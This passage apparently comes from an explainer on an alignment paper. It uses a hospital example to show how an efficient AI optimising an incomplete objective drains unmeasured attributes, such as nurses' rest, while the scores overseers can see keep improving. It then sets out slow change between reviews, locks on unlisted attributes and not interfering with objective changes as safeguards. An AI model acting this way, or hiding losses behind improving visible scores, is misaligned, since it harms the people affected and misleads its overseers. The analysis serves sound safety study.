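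They therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning it takes resources from other attributes only to put them into its objective. They also assume that each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to raise. By Theorem 3, the objective should then contain the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones where an extra unit of budget does the most good. If these sensitivities are strictly higher than all the others, any small gain in the objective is a gain overall.

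Suppose the old software had left the hospital with unbalanced scores of 8 for patients treated, 4 for safety, 4 for access and 2 for staff rest. These scores use the full budget of 100 and total 18. Rest has the highest sensitivity and patients treated the lowest, so under the theorem the successor should pursue rest and, for now, drop its target for patients treated.

In the worst case, the successor takes everything it needs from safety. The total rises to 18.32, when rest and safety are both 3.16, and then declines. It has lost all of that gain when rest reaches 4 and safety falls to 2. If the successor continues until no safety is left, the total falls to 16.47.

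Proposition 4 therefore requires the AI to move slowly enough that it cannot leave the region of guaranteed improvement between reviews. If rest rises by half a point a week, the total is near its peak at a review after two weeks, but back at 18 at a review after four. The AI also must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective, which Nayebi's highest-ranked rules are meant to protect.

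Progress can stall even with frequent reviews. When the objective includes one attribute, the guarantee ends once the two most sensitive attributes are equal, as rest and safety are at 3.16. The hospital would then be stuck at 18.32, while still treating far more patients than its best balance would allow.

Proposition 5 avoids this by combining revision with the lock. At each review, the person lets the AI trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, and everything else stays constant. In the hospital, this procedure reaches the best possible total in three steps.

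| Step | Scores the successor may change | Patients treated | Safety | Access | Staff rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 | Patients treated and rest | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 2 | Patients treated and safety | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| 3 | Access and rest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

These results depend on someone knowing how much every attribute currently matters, including those outside the objective. That is hard for a hospital that may not know what it has failed to list. Suppose the board has never measured nurses' rest and starts by asking for more safety. An efficient successor could take the resources from that rest, and the true total would fall from the first day. Once rest was gone, the true total would be 16.47, while the combined total of the three scores the board could see would have risen from 16 to 16.47. More frequent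 reviews wouldn't help, because each would show an improvement.

The lock would limit the damage from the board's ignorance. If the successor could rebalance only the three known scores and had to leave the nurses' rest at 2, each of the three would end at 5.66, and all four would total 18.97. That is below 20 but above the old software's 18, and the nurses would lose no rest. But the successor would have to hold rest constant even though nobody at the hospital had thought to measure it.
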